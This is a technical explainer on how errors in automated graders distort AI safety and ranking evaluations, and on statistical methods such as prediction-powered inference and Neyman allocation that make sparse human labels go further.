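Labels on flagged outputs show how many flags were false. They give no information about harmful outputs that the grader let through. If q is the share of a model's outputs that the grader flags, p the share of those flags that are correct, and m the share of unflagged outputs that are in fact harmful, then

harm rate = q · p + (1 − q) · m

An audit of flagged outputs measures p but not m. Suppose the grader flags 60% of model A's outputs and 40% of model B's, and humans confirm 30% of A's flags and 70% of B's.

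| | Model A | Model B | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the grader | 60% | 40% | A |
| False flags removed | 0.6 · 0.3 = 18% | 0.4 · 0.7 = 28% | B |
| Missed harm added, if it makes up 30% of A's unflagged outputs and none of B's | 18% + 0.4 · 0.3 = 30% | 28% | A |

Correcting for false flags reverses the order of A and B, but counting the harmful outputs that the grader missed could reverse it again. Without labels on unflagged outputs, A's rate could be anywhere from 18% to 58% and B's from 28% to 88%. As with other unlabelled outputs, these ranges overlap, so they don't determine the order.

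The last row would require the grader to catch only 18 of A's 30 points of harm, a recall of 60%. Recall can be that low in practice. Gao (2026) compared graders with human majority votes on 596 outputs in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*. A classifier trained for the task had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835. Three chat models used as graders had similar or better precision, from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The one with the lowest recall missed 94% of the harmful outputs, although most of the outputs it flagged were harmful.

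Low recall alone does not change the order. The harm rate equals q · p divided by recall, so if recall is 60% for both models, A's rate is 30% and B's is 47%, and B is still more harmful. A is more harmful than B only if the grader's recall on A's outputs is less than 64% of its recall on B's. Gao's figures compare different graders, so they do not show how much one grader's recall varies between models.

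*Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that minor changes to an output that don't affect its safety can make a grader miss substantially more harm. Models differ in how they phrase, format and qualify their replies, so a grader could easily miss more of one model's harmful outputs than another's.

Missed harm matters even when it is rare, because most of a fairly safe model's outputs are unflagged. Suppose a grader flags 5% of a model's outputs and 22% of the flags are correct, which gives a harm rate of 1.1%. If just one in 100 of the unflagged outputs is harmful, the true rate is about 2.05%, nearly twice as high. Without labels on a random sample of unflagged outputs, an analyst comparing two safe models may therefore miss nearly half of the harm. The audit team argued that such labelling is wasteful, and in this example 99 of every 100 labels would find no harm.

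### Agreement between graders

A check that takes less work is to run several graders on the same outputs and see whether they agree. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in PandaGuard, a framework they used to test 49 models. They compared three chat models as graders (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B) with a rule that counts an attack as successful unless the reply begins with one of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Cohen's κ between the rule and the chat models was 0.071 to 0.126, little better than chance. The rule also gave higher attack success rates than the chat models in every category of harm.

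Most of this disagreement probably comes from different definitions of harm. The chat models rated each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success, whereas the rule counts any reply that does not begin like a refusal. For example, if the rule flags 40% of outputs and a chat model flags 5%, all of which the rule also flags, their labels would match on 65% of outputs. Since 59% would match by chance, κ would be only 0.15.

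The looser definition can still change a ranking. A similar rule for French and Hindi would count incoherent replies as successful attacks. On XL-SafetyBench, this would raise CroissantLLM's attack success rate from 8% to as much as 71% and Sarvam-105B's from 35% to about 36%.

Shen and colleagues call the agreement among the three chat models used as graders moderate, although all three had the same instructions. Agreement was higher for sexual content and harassment than for malware and economic harm. In the main results, attack success rates without added defences were below 3% for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o and above 20% for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-1.7B. Moderate disagreement among graders is unlikely to close that gap, but it could easily reorder the models below 3%. Shen and colleagues left human labelling to future work, so the figures cannot show which grader is right.

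High agreement would not settle that either. Choi and colleagues compared three newer graders with a human on 500 outputs from five countries.

| Pair | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|
| Human and GPT-5.2 (the benchmark's main grader) | 0.65 |
| Human and Gemini-3-Flash | 0.59 |
| Human and Qwen3.5-397B | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B | 0.69 |
| Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B | 0.84 |

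Like the two graders on TREC-COVID, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B agree with each other much more than either agrees with the human. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the graders were nearly unanimous on several requests but disagreed with the human labels. A majority vote among graders would not correct such errors.

### Random errors and errors that depend on the model

XL-SafetyBench provides the best evidence that grader errors may not matter much for a ranking. Its main grader, GPT-5.2, agreed with human labels on 82.9% of the 700 checked outputs. In 1,000 simulations, Choi and colleagues randomly flipped labels at rates based on the observed disagreement and ranked the models again. They also tried higher error rates, including one setting that doubled the assumed rate in five countries. The average rank correlation with the original order stayed between 0.933 and 0.975.

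As with lenient graders in search evaluation, grading errors that occur at the same rates for every model shrink the gaps between models without changing their order, apart from noise.

Random label errors add little noise to a model's attack success rate when it is measured over thousands of outputs. If 17% of labels flip at random, the flips add a standard deviation of about 0.6 points over 4,500 outputs and 1.8 points over 450. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, which were 2.9 points apart on 4,500 outputs each, would swap places in about 1% of simulations. The local models SOLAR-100B and Iberian-7B, 0.9 points apart on about 450 outputs each, would swap in about 40%. The ten widely used models were far apart, with attack success rates from 2.8% for Claude-4.5-Sonnet to 98.8% for Mistral-Large-3. Rankings would be less stable on a benchmark with closer scores or fewer outputs. In *Style Over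 Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that a safety ranking of four models could change with the choice of grader or through sampling alone.

Random flips do not model a grader that treats one model's outputs differently from another's, and Choi and colleagues state that their simulations do not rule out this kind of systematic bias. A fairly small bias could reverse the ranking of two models with close scores. About half of GPT-5.4's and Gemini-3-Flash's outputs were labelled harmless. If the grader wrongly flagged harmless outputs 6 percentage points more often for Gemini-3-Flash than for GPT-5.4, that alone would account for the 2.9-point gap between them.

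The human check was too small to detect a difference of this size. Even if all 700 outputs had come from the ten widely used models, each model would have had about 70, perhaps 35 of them harmless. A false-flag rate of 17% estimated from 35 outputs has a standard error of about 6 points. The same bias would not reverse the order of Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Mistral-Large-3, because the grader would have to be wrong about nearly all of one model's outputs.

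For a large gap to reverse, as in the example of models A and B, the grader's error rates must differ greatly between the two models. With equal error rates, A's higher share of flags would have meant more harm. In the second row of that table, if the grader missed nothing, it wrongly flagged 51% of A's harmless outputs and 17% of B's. In the third row, it flagged 60% of A's harmful outputs and 60% of A's harmless ones, so its verdicts on A did not help distinguish the two. This case is extreme, but some grader and model pairs in *A Coin Flip for Safety* came close to it on the flagged outputs.

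A single precision figure for the whole benchmark cannot show this problem, because multiplying every model's flagged share by the same number does not change their order. The reversal between A and B appears only because humans checked each model's flags separately.

Grader errors are most likely to cancel when the two models being compared write similarly, refuse similarly and produce similar kinds of harm. They probably do not cancel when one model gives incoherent replies, wraps harmful content in disclaimers, or fails mainly on subjects that the grader judges badly. Checking whether they cancel requires human labels on a random sample of each model's outputs, as in search evaluation. The sample must include outputs the grader did not flag, and it must be larger when the two models' scores are closer.

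## Choosing which outputs humans label and correcting the grader's scores, 2021 to 2026

Human labels on a random sample can correct a grader's scores as well as check them. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others published in 2023, uses the grader's errors on such a sample to adjust the grader's average score. Other methods select the outputs for people to label, so that a few hundred labels give as precise a score as possible.

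### Correcting the grader's average

Suppose a grader has labelled all N outputs of a model, and people have labelled a random sample of n of them. Let G be the grader's label for an output and H the human label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Then

corrected score = mean of G over all N outputs + mean of (H − G) over the sample

The second term estimates the grader's average error. Like inferred average precision, the method depends on the sample being random. If it is, the corrected score is right on average, and a poor grader only makes it noisier.

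Suppose a grader flags 20% of model A's 1,000 outputs and 17% of model B's as harmful, and people check 100 random outputs from each. In A's sample, the grader wrongly flagged nine outputs and missed one that was harmful, so the correction is −8 points and A's score falls to 12%. In B's sample, it wrongly flagged three and missed one, so the correction is −2 points and B's score falls to 15%. The correction reverses the ranking, so B now looks more harmful than A.

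The corrections are estimates too. Each has a standard error of

SE = √(V/n · (1 − n/N))

where V is the variance of H − G. This gives 2.9 points for A and 1.9 for B, and so about 3.5 points for the difference between them. The 3-point gap is smaller than its own standard error, and 100 labels per model do not settle the order.

A later version, PPI++, gives the grader's labels an adjustable weight λ:

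corrected score = λ · mean of G over all N outputs + mean of (H − λG) over the sample

With λ = 0 the grader's scores are not used, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The best weight is the covariance of H and G divided by the variance of G, which is about 0.54 for A and 0.81 for B. The last column shows how many labels would make a 3-point gap significant at the 95% level.

| Method | Standard error of the difference, 100 labels per model | Labels needed per model |
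|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 4.6 points | about 500 |
| Grader at full weight | 3.5 points | about 360 |
| Grader at the best weight | 2.9 points | about 290 |

The last row is slightly optimistic, because an analyst has to estimate λ from the same labels.

As with the safety benchmarks, each model needs its own sample, which must include unflagged outputs. Applying the average correction of −5 points to both models would leave them in the grader's order. The method also assumes that human labels are correct, so it cannot remove labellers' errors.

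Divekar (2026) applied the method to Precision@4, the share of relevant products among a search engine's first four results, in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*. Precision@4 is calculated for each query from labels on individual products. The grader estimates the probability that each product is relevant, and the average of the four probabilities is the query's expected precision. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 give an expected precision of 0.50.

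On a public shopping benchmark, Divekar combined 30 human-labelled queries with 60,000 that Claude 3 Sonnet had graded. Adding the graded queries reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about what 48 human-labelled queries would have given without a grader. Adding only 3,000 graded queries gave nearly the same standard error. This error is still large for a ranking, because two search engines measured on separate samples of this size would have to differ by almost 10 points for the difference to be significant at the 95% level.

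Divekar also ranked three versions of a production search system with 100 human labels and 8,400 grader labels. The grader's labels alone had not distinguished the three versions. An A/B test, which shows different versions to different customers, confirmed the order, and the top version raised daily sales by 4.07%. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a random guess would order three versions correctly one time in six, and sales depend on more than the relevance of the first four results.

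### How many human labels a grader can replace

The saving depends on how closely the grader's labels follow the human ones. If ρ is the correlation between them, the analyst uses the best weight and grader labels are plentiful, then

variance of the corrected score = (1 − ρ²) · variance from the human labels alone

and n human labels do the work of n/(1 − ρ²). In the example, 100 labels would do the work of about 180 for A and 370 for B.

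A grader that is no more accurate than the model it grades can at most halve the number of human labels needed. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly and the grader judges 90% of those answers correctly. In the best case, the grader rejects every wrong answer and its only errors are rejecting correct ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human labels combined with the grader's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 180 human labels alone. If half the grader's errors are instead wrong answers that it accepts, ρ² falls to 0.20 and the 100 labels are equivalent to only 125. The best case multiplies the effective number of labels by twice the model's accuracy, which cannot exceed two.

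*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier: LLM as Judge Won't Beat Twice the Data* (Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt, 2025) shows that when a grader is no more accurate than the evaluated model, correcting its scores cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This condition is likely to hold when a developer releases a model stronger than any existing grader. A grader with access to a reference answer or a program's test results may be much more accurate than the model, in which case the limit does not apply.

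Cost matters as well as accuracy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out what share of outputs to send to the expensive rater when a cheap one labels everything. With the grader at full weight, the best fixed share is

p = √( (c_G/c_H) · E / (Var(H) − E) )

where c_G and c_H are the costs of a grader label and a human label, and E is the average of (H − G)². For yes-or-no labels, E is simply the grader's error rate. The formula assumes that new outputs are unlimited and come independently from one source. If E exceeds Var(H) · c_H/(c_H + c_G), the grader is not worth using, and people should label every output.

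Suppose a human label costs 100 times as much as a grader label, and the same grader scores models A and B. For model A, the grader's error rate is 10% and the variance of the human labels is 0.106, so people should label 42% of outputs, and using the grader reduces the cost of a given precision by less than 1%. For model B, the error rate is 4% and the variance is 0.128, so people should label 7% of outputs, and using the grader reduces the cost by 59%.

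This is harder with safe models. If 2% of a model's outputs are harmful, the variance of the human labels is just under 0.02, and a grader that mislabels 2% of outputs is already too inaccurate to help at full weight. A smaller weight recovers part of the benefit, but 98% accuracy does not guarantee that fewer human labels will be needed.

### Labelling some outputs more often than others

So far, every output has had the same chance of being labeled by a human. Unequal chances can give a more precise score if the analyst knows them and corrects for them.

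Suppose the analyst divides the outputs into groups, for example by the grader's score. Let W be a group's share of all outputs, S the standard deviation of the human labels in it, and n the number of outputs that people label. The score is the average of the group means, weighted by W, and its variance is approximately

Σ W² · S² / n

One more label in a group lowers the variance by about W²S²/n². If this amount is larger in one group than in another, moving a label to that group improves the estimate. The best split therefore makes it equal everywhere, which means

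n proportional to W · S

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman. Groups get more labels if they are large or if their labels vary a lot.

Suppose about 1% of the outputs in a group of 900 are harmful, and half of those in a group of 100 are. The standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.5. If labels are allocated in proportion to group size times standard deviation, 140 labels are split into 900 · 0.1 = 90 for the first group and 100 · 0.5 = 50 for the second.

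| | Labels in the large group | Labels in the small group | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 126 | 14 | 0.000243 | 1.6 points |
| Neyman | 90 | 50 | 0.000140 | 1.2 points |

The variance falls by 42%, or by 49% if the calculation also accounts for the groups' finite sizes, because 50 labels cover half of the small group.

The analyst must then weight the groups by their true sizes. The correct harm rate is 0.9 · 1% + 0.1 · 50% = 5.9%. A plain average of the 140 labels would give about 18.5%, because the small group makes up 10% of the outputs but 36% of the labels. A second model with a harm rate of 10%, measured on an ordinary random sample, would look much safer than this one even though it is more harmful. More labels would not correct the error, because the plain average converges to the wrong value.

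*Active testing*, which Jannik Kossen and others introduced in 2021, chooses individual outputs instead of groups. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts where the tested model is likely to fail, and those outputs get a higher chance of being labeled. To correct for this, the analyst divides each label by the probability that its output was chosen, so an output with a 50% chance counts twice and one with a 1% chance counts 100 times.

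These weights can undo the benefit. If the surrogate is confident about an output that the tested model gets wrong, that output is unlikely to be selected for labeling, but it shifts the score a lot when it is. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the 2021 approach to models that write out their answers. The adapted method did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks.

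They returned to groups. In their method, a smaller model answers each question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the others fall into four groups according to how much the answers vary. Each group receives labels in proportion to

group size · (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75)

where p is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The square root replaces the unknown standard deviation and never exceeds 0.5. The added 0.75 therefore keeps the split cautious, with no question more than 1.67 times as likely to get a label as another.

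With 70 labels, this method reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with a random sample, which corresponds to a 15% smaller standard error. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels to match the precision of a random sample. In one detailed test, grouping lowered the squared error by 9% with a proportional split, 16% with the cautious Neyman split, and 17% with a split based on the true standard deviations, so improving on the Neyman split for the same groups would have gained little.

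Zeli Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is right on average for any grouping if people label at least one randomly chosen output in every group. The size of the gain is not guaranteed, because it depends on whether the smaller model does poorly on the same questions as the larger one. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the tests do not cover open-ended outputs.

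### Transferring a selection rule to a new model

Angelopoulos and colleagues combined selective labelling with a grader. Their best rule sends an output to the expensive rater with a probability proportional to the grader's expected error on it (the square root of the expected squared error), capped at 100%. To use the rule, an analyst must know where the grader is likely to be wrong, but a new model's outputs have no labels yet to show this.

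One solution is to learn the rule from older models. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this by estimating GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts, with settings taken from comparisons between other models. The rule reached a typical error of 5 percentage points at about 40% of the cost of using the expensive rater alone. However, the expensive rater was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small model trained to imitate it. Human votes are harder to predict, so the saving would probably be smaller with human raters.

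Most of the gain came from having a good, cheap rater. Choosing individually which outputs humans would label was little better than having them label a fixed random share, except on a subset from which the researchers had removed the outputs of medium difficulty. When the researchers had no older models to learn from and paid for 200 initial labels instead, the gain was smaller but still consistent.

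A badly transferred rule wastes labels and can leave the score noisier than a plain random sample would, but it does not bias the score, because the analyst divides by the probabilities actually used. Transfer is therefore a reasonable way to evaluate a model added to an existing benchmark, though it requires more caution if the new model fails in different ways from the old ones.

### Simple groups compared with active selection

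Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, asked whether such methods beat a much simpler use of the grader. In the simpler method, the analyst sorts the outputs by grader score, divides them into ten equal groups, has humans label a random sample of the same proportion from each group, and averages the human labels. This method uses the grader's scores only to form the groups.

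Their main test used 19 question-answering systems, each with 1,000 answers. People had already judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer, so the researchers could hide these labels, reveal 250 per system, and compare the estimated score with the true one. RobustASI, a published active method, had a lower squared error than its own random-sampling version for 18 of the 19 systems. It had a lower error than the ten simple groups for only four systems, and another active method did for seven. RobustASI limits only the expected number of labels, and it used more than 250 in about 48% of runs.

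The choice of comparison explains the difference. Most studies compare a new method with a random sample that ignores the grader, so beating that sample shows only that the grader's scores contain useful information. Sampling with the ten groups already uses most of that information. On three sets of human preferences, sampling without the groups gave a squared error 7% to 62% higher.

Prediction-powered inference also adds little once the outputs are grouped, because outputs in a narrow group have nearly the same grader score and the correction relies on differences in that score. With ten groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5%. Without groups, a fitted correction reduced it by 5% to 38% on the preference data. An analyst can therefore use either method alone and get much of the benefit of both.

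Neyman allocation was riskier. Yang Liu and colleagues estimated each group's standard deviation from the grader's probabilities and gave more labels to groups with larger estimates. The squared error fell for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but rose for the other six, by as much as 71.7%. In the worst case, the grader gave all 100 answers in the top group a near-certain probability of having good support, but people judged that only 77% of them did. Because the grader's probabilities implied little variation within the group, the rule cut its labels from 25 to 5, which made the group's contribution to the estimate's variance more than six times as large.

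The grader's overconfidence seems to be the general cause. Making its probabilities more extreme raised the error in 26 of 27 tests, and making them less extreme lowered it in 20. An analyst could instead collect some human labels first to learn where people disagree with the grader. A cautious version of this lowered the error for 17 of the 19 systems, but the usual 95% confidence intervals then contained the true score in only 88% to 94% of runs, because the first labels had influenced how many more labels each group received.

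### A better score can give a worse ranking

All the gains above are for one model's score, but a ranking depends on the differences between models' scores. When humans label the models' outputs on the same questions, part of the error cancels in the difference. Picking the most informative outputs for each model separately reduces the variance of each score, but the models may then share fewer labelled questions, so less of the error cancels.

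Yang Liu and colleagues found that this happens in practice. With 250 labels per system, Neyman allocation improved the scores of most of the 19 systems. Yet it identified the best system in 97.2% of runs, compared with 99.1% for the proportional split, and put slightly more pairs in the wrong order (6.9% against 6.7%). With 100 labels per system, it picked the wrong system as best in 14.2% of runs, compared with 10.1% for the proportional split. Weaker cancellation accounted for about 80% of the increase in the average variance of the differences. For the best system and its two closest rivals, the increase came mainly from larger individual variances.

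The right method depends on whether an analyst wants to find the best system or rank all of them. A variant that reused some labels from an earlier round reduced the share of reversed pairs to 6.4%, but it found the best system in only 98.7% of runs.

When labellers make mistakes, an organiser with a fixed budget can either collect one label per item for many items, or collect several labels per item for fewer items and take the majority. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt favour one label per item for deciding which of two classifiers is better on yes-or-no questions.

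Suppose each label is wrong 20% of the time and the organiser can pay for 300 labels. Labelling 300 items once each shrinks the expected gap between two models to 60% of its true size. Labelling 100 items three times each and taking the majority label cuts the error rate to about 10%, so the gap keeps 79% of its size, but using a third as many items makes the noise 1.73 times as large. Relative to the noise, the gap is therefore 31% larger with single labels.

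This calculation assumes that labelling errors are independent and equally likely on every item, and that additional items cost nothing. It also applies only to the ranking of models, not to their scores. With single labels that are wrong 20% of the time, a classifier that is truly 80% accurate would score 68%. Checking whether a model passes a fixed threshold therefore requires measuring the labelling error rate, and repeated labels on some items help with this.

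### Giving more labels to the leading models

If only the top of a ranking matters, an organiser can also save labels by judging weak models less often. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with human scores from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. The data covered 37 contests from 2023 to 2025, averaging 15 systems and 570 items each. In the simulations, every system first received labels on five items, and then the program chose systems with probability proportional to 1/rank, updating the ranks as it went. Among 15 systems, the current leader gets about 30% of the labels and the last one 2%, compared with 7% each under an equal split.

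They measured success with a version of Kendall's τ that weights each pair of systems by 1/(r₁² · r₂²), where r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' ranks. Averaged over budgets, this measure was 0.951 with rank-based sampling and 0.924 with equal sampling. A program that used the true ranking to choose each next label scored no higher than 0.951.

This measure gives very little weight to most of the ranking. Swapping first and second place carries about 11,000 times the penalty of swapping 14th and 15th. The researchers proved that sampling by 1/rank is the best strategy for these weights, assuming that the systems' average scores have independent, normally distributed errors and that individual scores have the same variance for every system. They report that the equal-variance assumption fails in the real data. The same proof shows that equal sampling is best when all systems matter equally.

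A second rule assigns the next label to the system where it would most increase confidence in the order of the top pairs. Unlike the rank-based rule, it stops assigning labels to a leader that is far ahead. It also suits a system that joins late, which quickly receives more labels because having only a few leaves many of its comparisons uncertain. This second rule scored 0.950, practically the same as the rank-based rule.

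When systems have different numbers of labels, people must label the items in random order. Suppose they score the easy half of a test before the hard half. System X averages 90 on the easy half and 60 on the hard half, for an overall average of 75. System Y averages 85 on the easy half and has no labels on the hard half. Y appears to lead by ten points, although it scored lower than X on the only half labeled for both.

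The simulations showed this effect clearly. With the easiest items first, the weighted τ for rank-based sampling fell to 0.849, below the 0.873 of equal sampling. Zouhar and colleagues then estimated a quality for each system and a difficulty for each item, and used them to fill in the missing scores:

expected score = quality of the system + difficulty of the item

This gives Y an estimated score of 70 in the example, five points below X. In the simulations, it raised the result to 0.903. It assumes that a hard item lowers every system's score by the same amount, which is doubtful if systems have different weaknesses.

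Even with random order, a good system that is unlucky on its first five items drops in the ranking and then receives few labels to help it recover. Every system keeps some chance of selection, so the ranking is eventually correct, but the budget may run out first. Annotators may also become stricter as they see more good translations. WMT used dynamic sampling for its live human evaluation in 2026, which will show more about any change in strictness than simulations with existing scores can.

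### Votes chosen during the evaluation

A preference leaderboard has no fixed set of outputs to sample from, and its operator often chooses pairs of models on the basis of earlier votes. PP-Rank, which Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, combines reweighting with a grader for this situation. For one pair of models, its estimate of the win rate is

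λ · mean of G over prompts without votes + (1/T) · Σ (H − λG)/π

T is the total number of votes on the leaderboard, and the sum covers only the votes on this pair. H is the vote, G is the grader's prediction of it, and π is the operator's probability of choosing this pair at that moment. The ranking comes from applying the same correction to the equations that determine the Bradley-Terry scores.

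Reweighting is needed because the Bradley-Terry formula is only an approximation. It gives each model a single strength, but a model may be strong on some prompts or against some opponents and weak on others. No set of scores then fits every pair of models, and without reweighting, the pairs with the most votes influence the scores most. Two operators with different rules for choosing pairs could therefore publish different rankings of the same models, however many votes they collected.

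Sargent and colleagues tested this with ten models, 10,000 votes, and 30,000 further prompts that only the grader judged. For each rule, they computed 90% confidence intervals for the score difference between every pair of models. The table shows how often the interval contained the true difference for the pair where it did so least often. For a valid method, this figure should be near 90%.

| How the operator chose pairs | Votes only, not reweighted | Votes only, reweighted | PPI++ (not reweighted) | PP-Rank |
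|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the top five | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Mostly between models with close scores | 50% | 87% | 0% | 88% |
| Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| A variant of its 2025 rule | 72% | 88% | 17% | 88% |

The 2024 rule did little harm because it chose pairs almost equally often. Under the other rules, adding a grader without reweighting produced wrong results with very high confidence.

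When pairs came mostly from the top five, PP-Rank's scores had a 36% lower squared error than reweighted votes alone, and it got the whole ranking right in 36% of runs instead of 29%. In a separate test using votes alone, the method could certify which model was best in 38% of runs when all pairs were equally likely to be chosen, and in 52% when the operator concentrated on models that might still be first. Adding the grader raised this to 74%.

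The votes in these experiments came from a reward model, a program that scores replies, rather than from people. It always picks the same reply from the same pair. Human voters disagree with one another, which limits how well any grader can predict a single vote, so the gains on a real leaderboard could be considerably smaller. Still, real leaderboards need more precision. In October 2026, the statistical uncertainty on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena (formerly LMArena) was so large that the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

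The guarantees also require the operator to record the probability of every choice and to keep showing every pair at least occasionally. The mix of prompts must stay the same, but Chatbot Arena's changed between 2023 and 2024. Sargent and colleagues prove that a grader cannot remove the need for continued human votes. If the chance of showing a pair shrinks towards zero, no method can estimate its win rate as precisely as the total number of votes would normally allow, because even a grader with the exact odds cannot predict how a particular person will vote.

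A good grader can still reduce the cost of collecting votes. In another simulation, with four models at very different prices, the operator showed the two cheapest models as often as possible and the expensive ones only as often as the target precision required. PP-Rank cut the cost of running the models by 41% when the grader's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the true preference probabilities, by 14% when the correlation was 0.71, and by 2% when it was 0.32.
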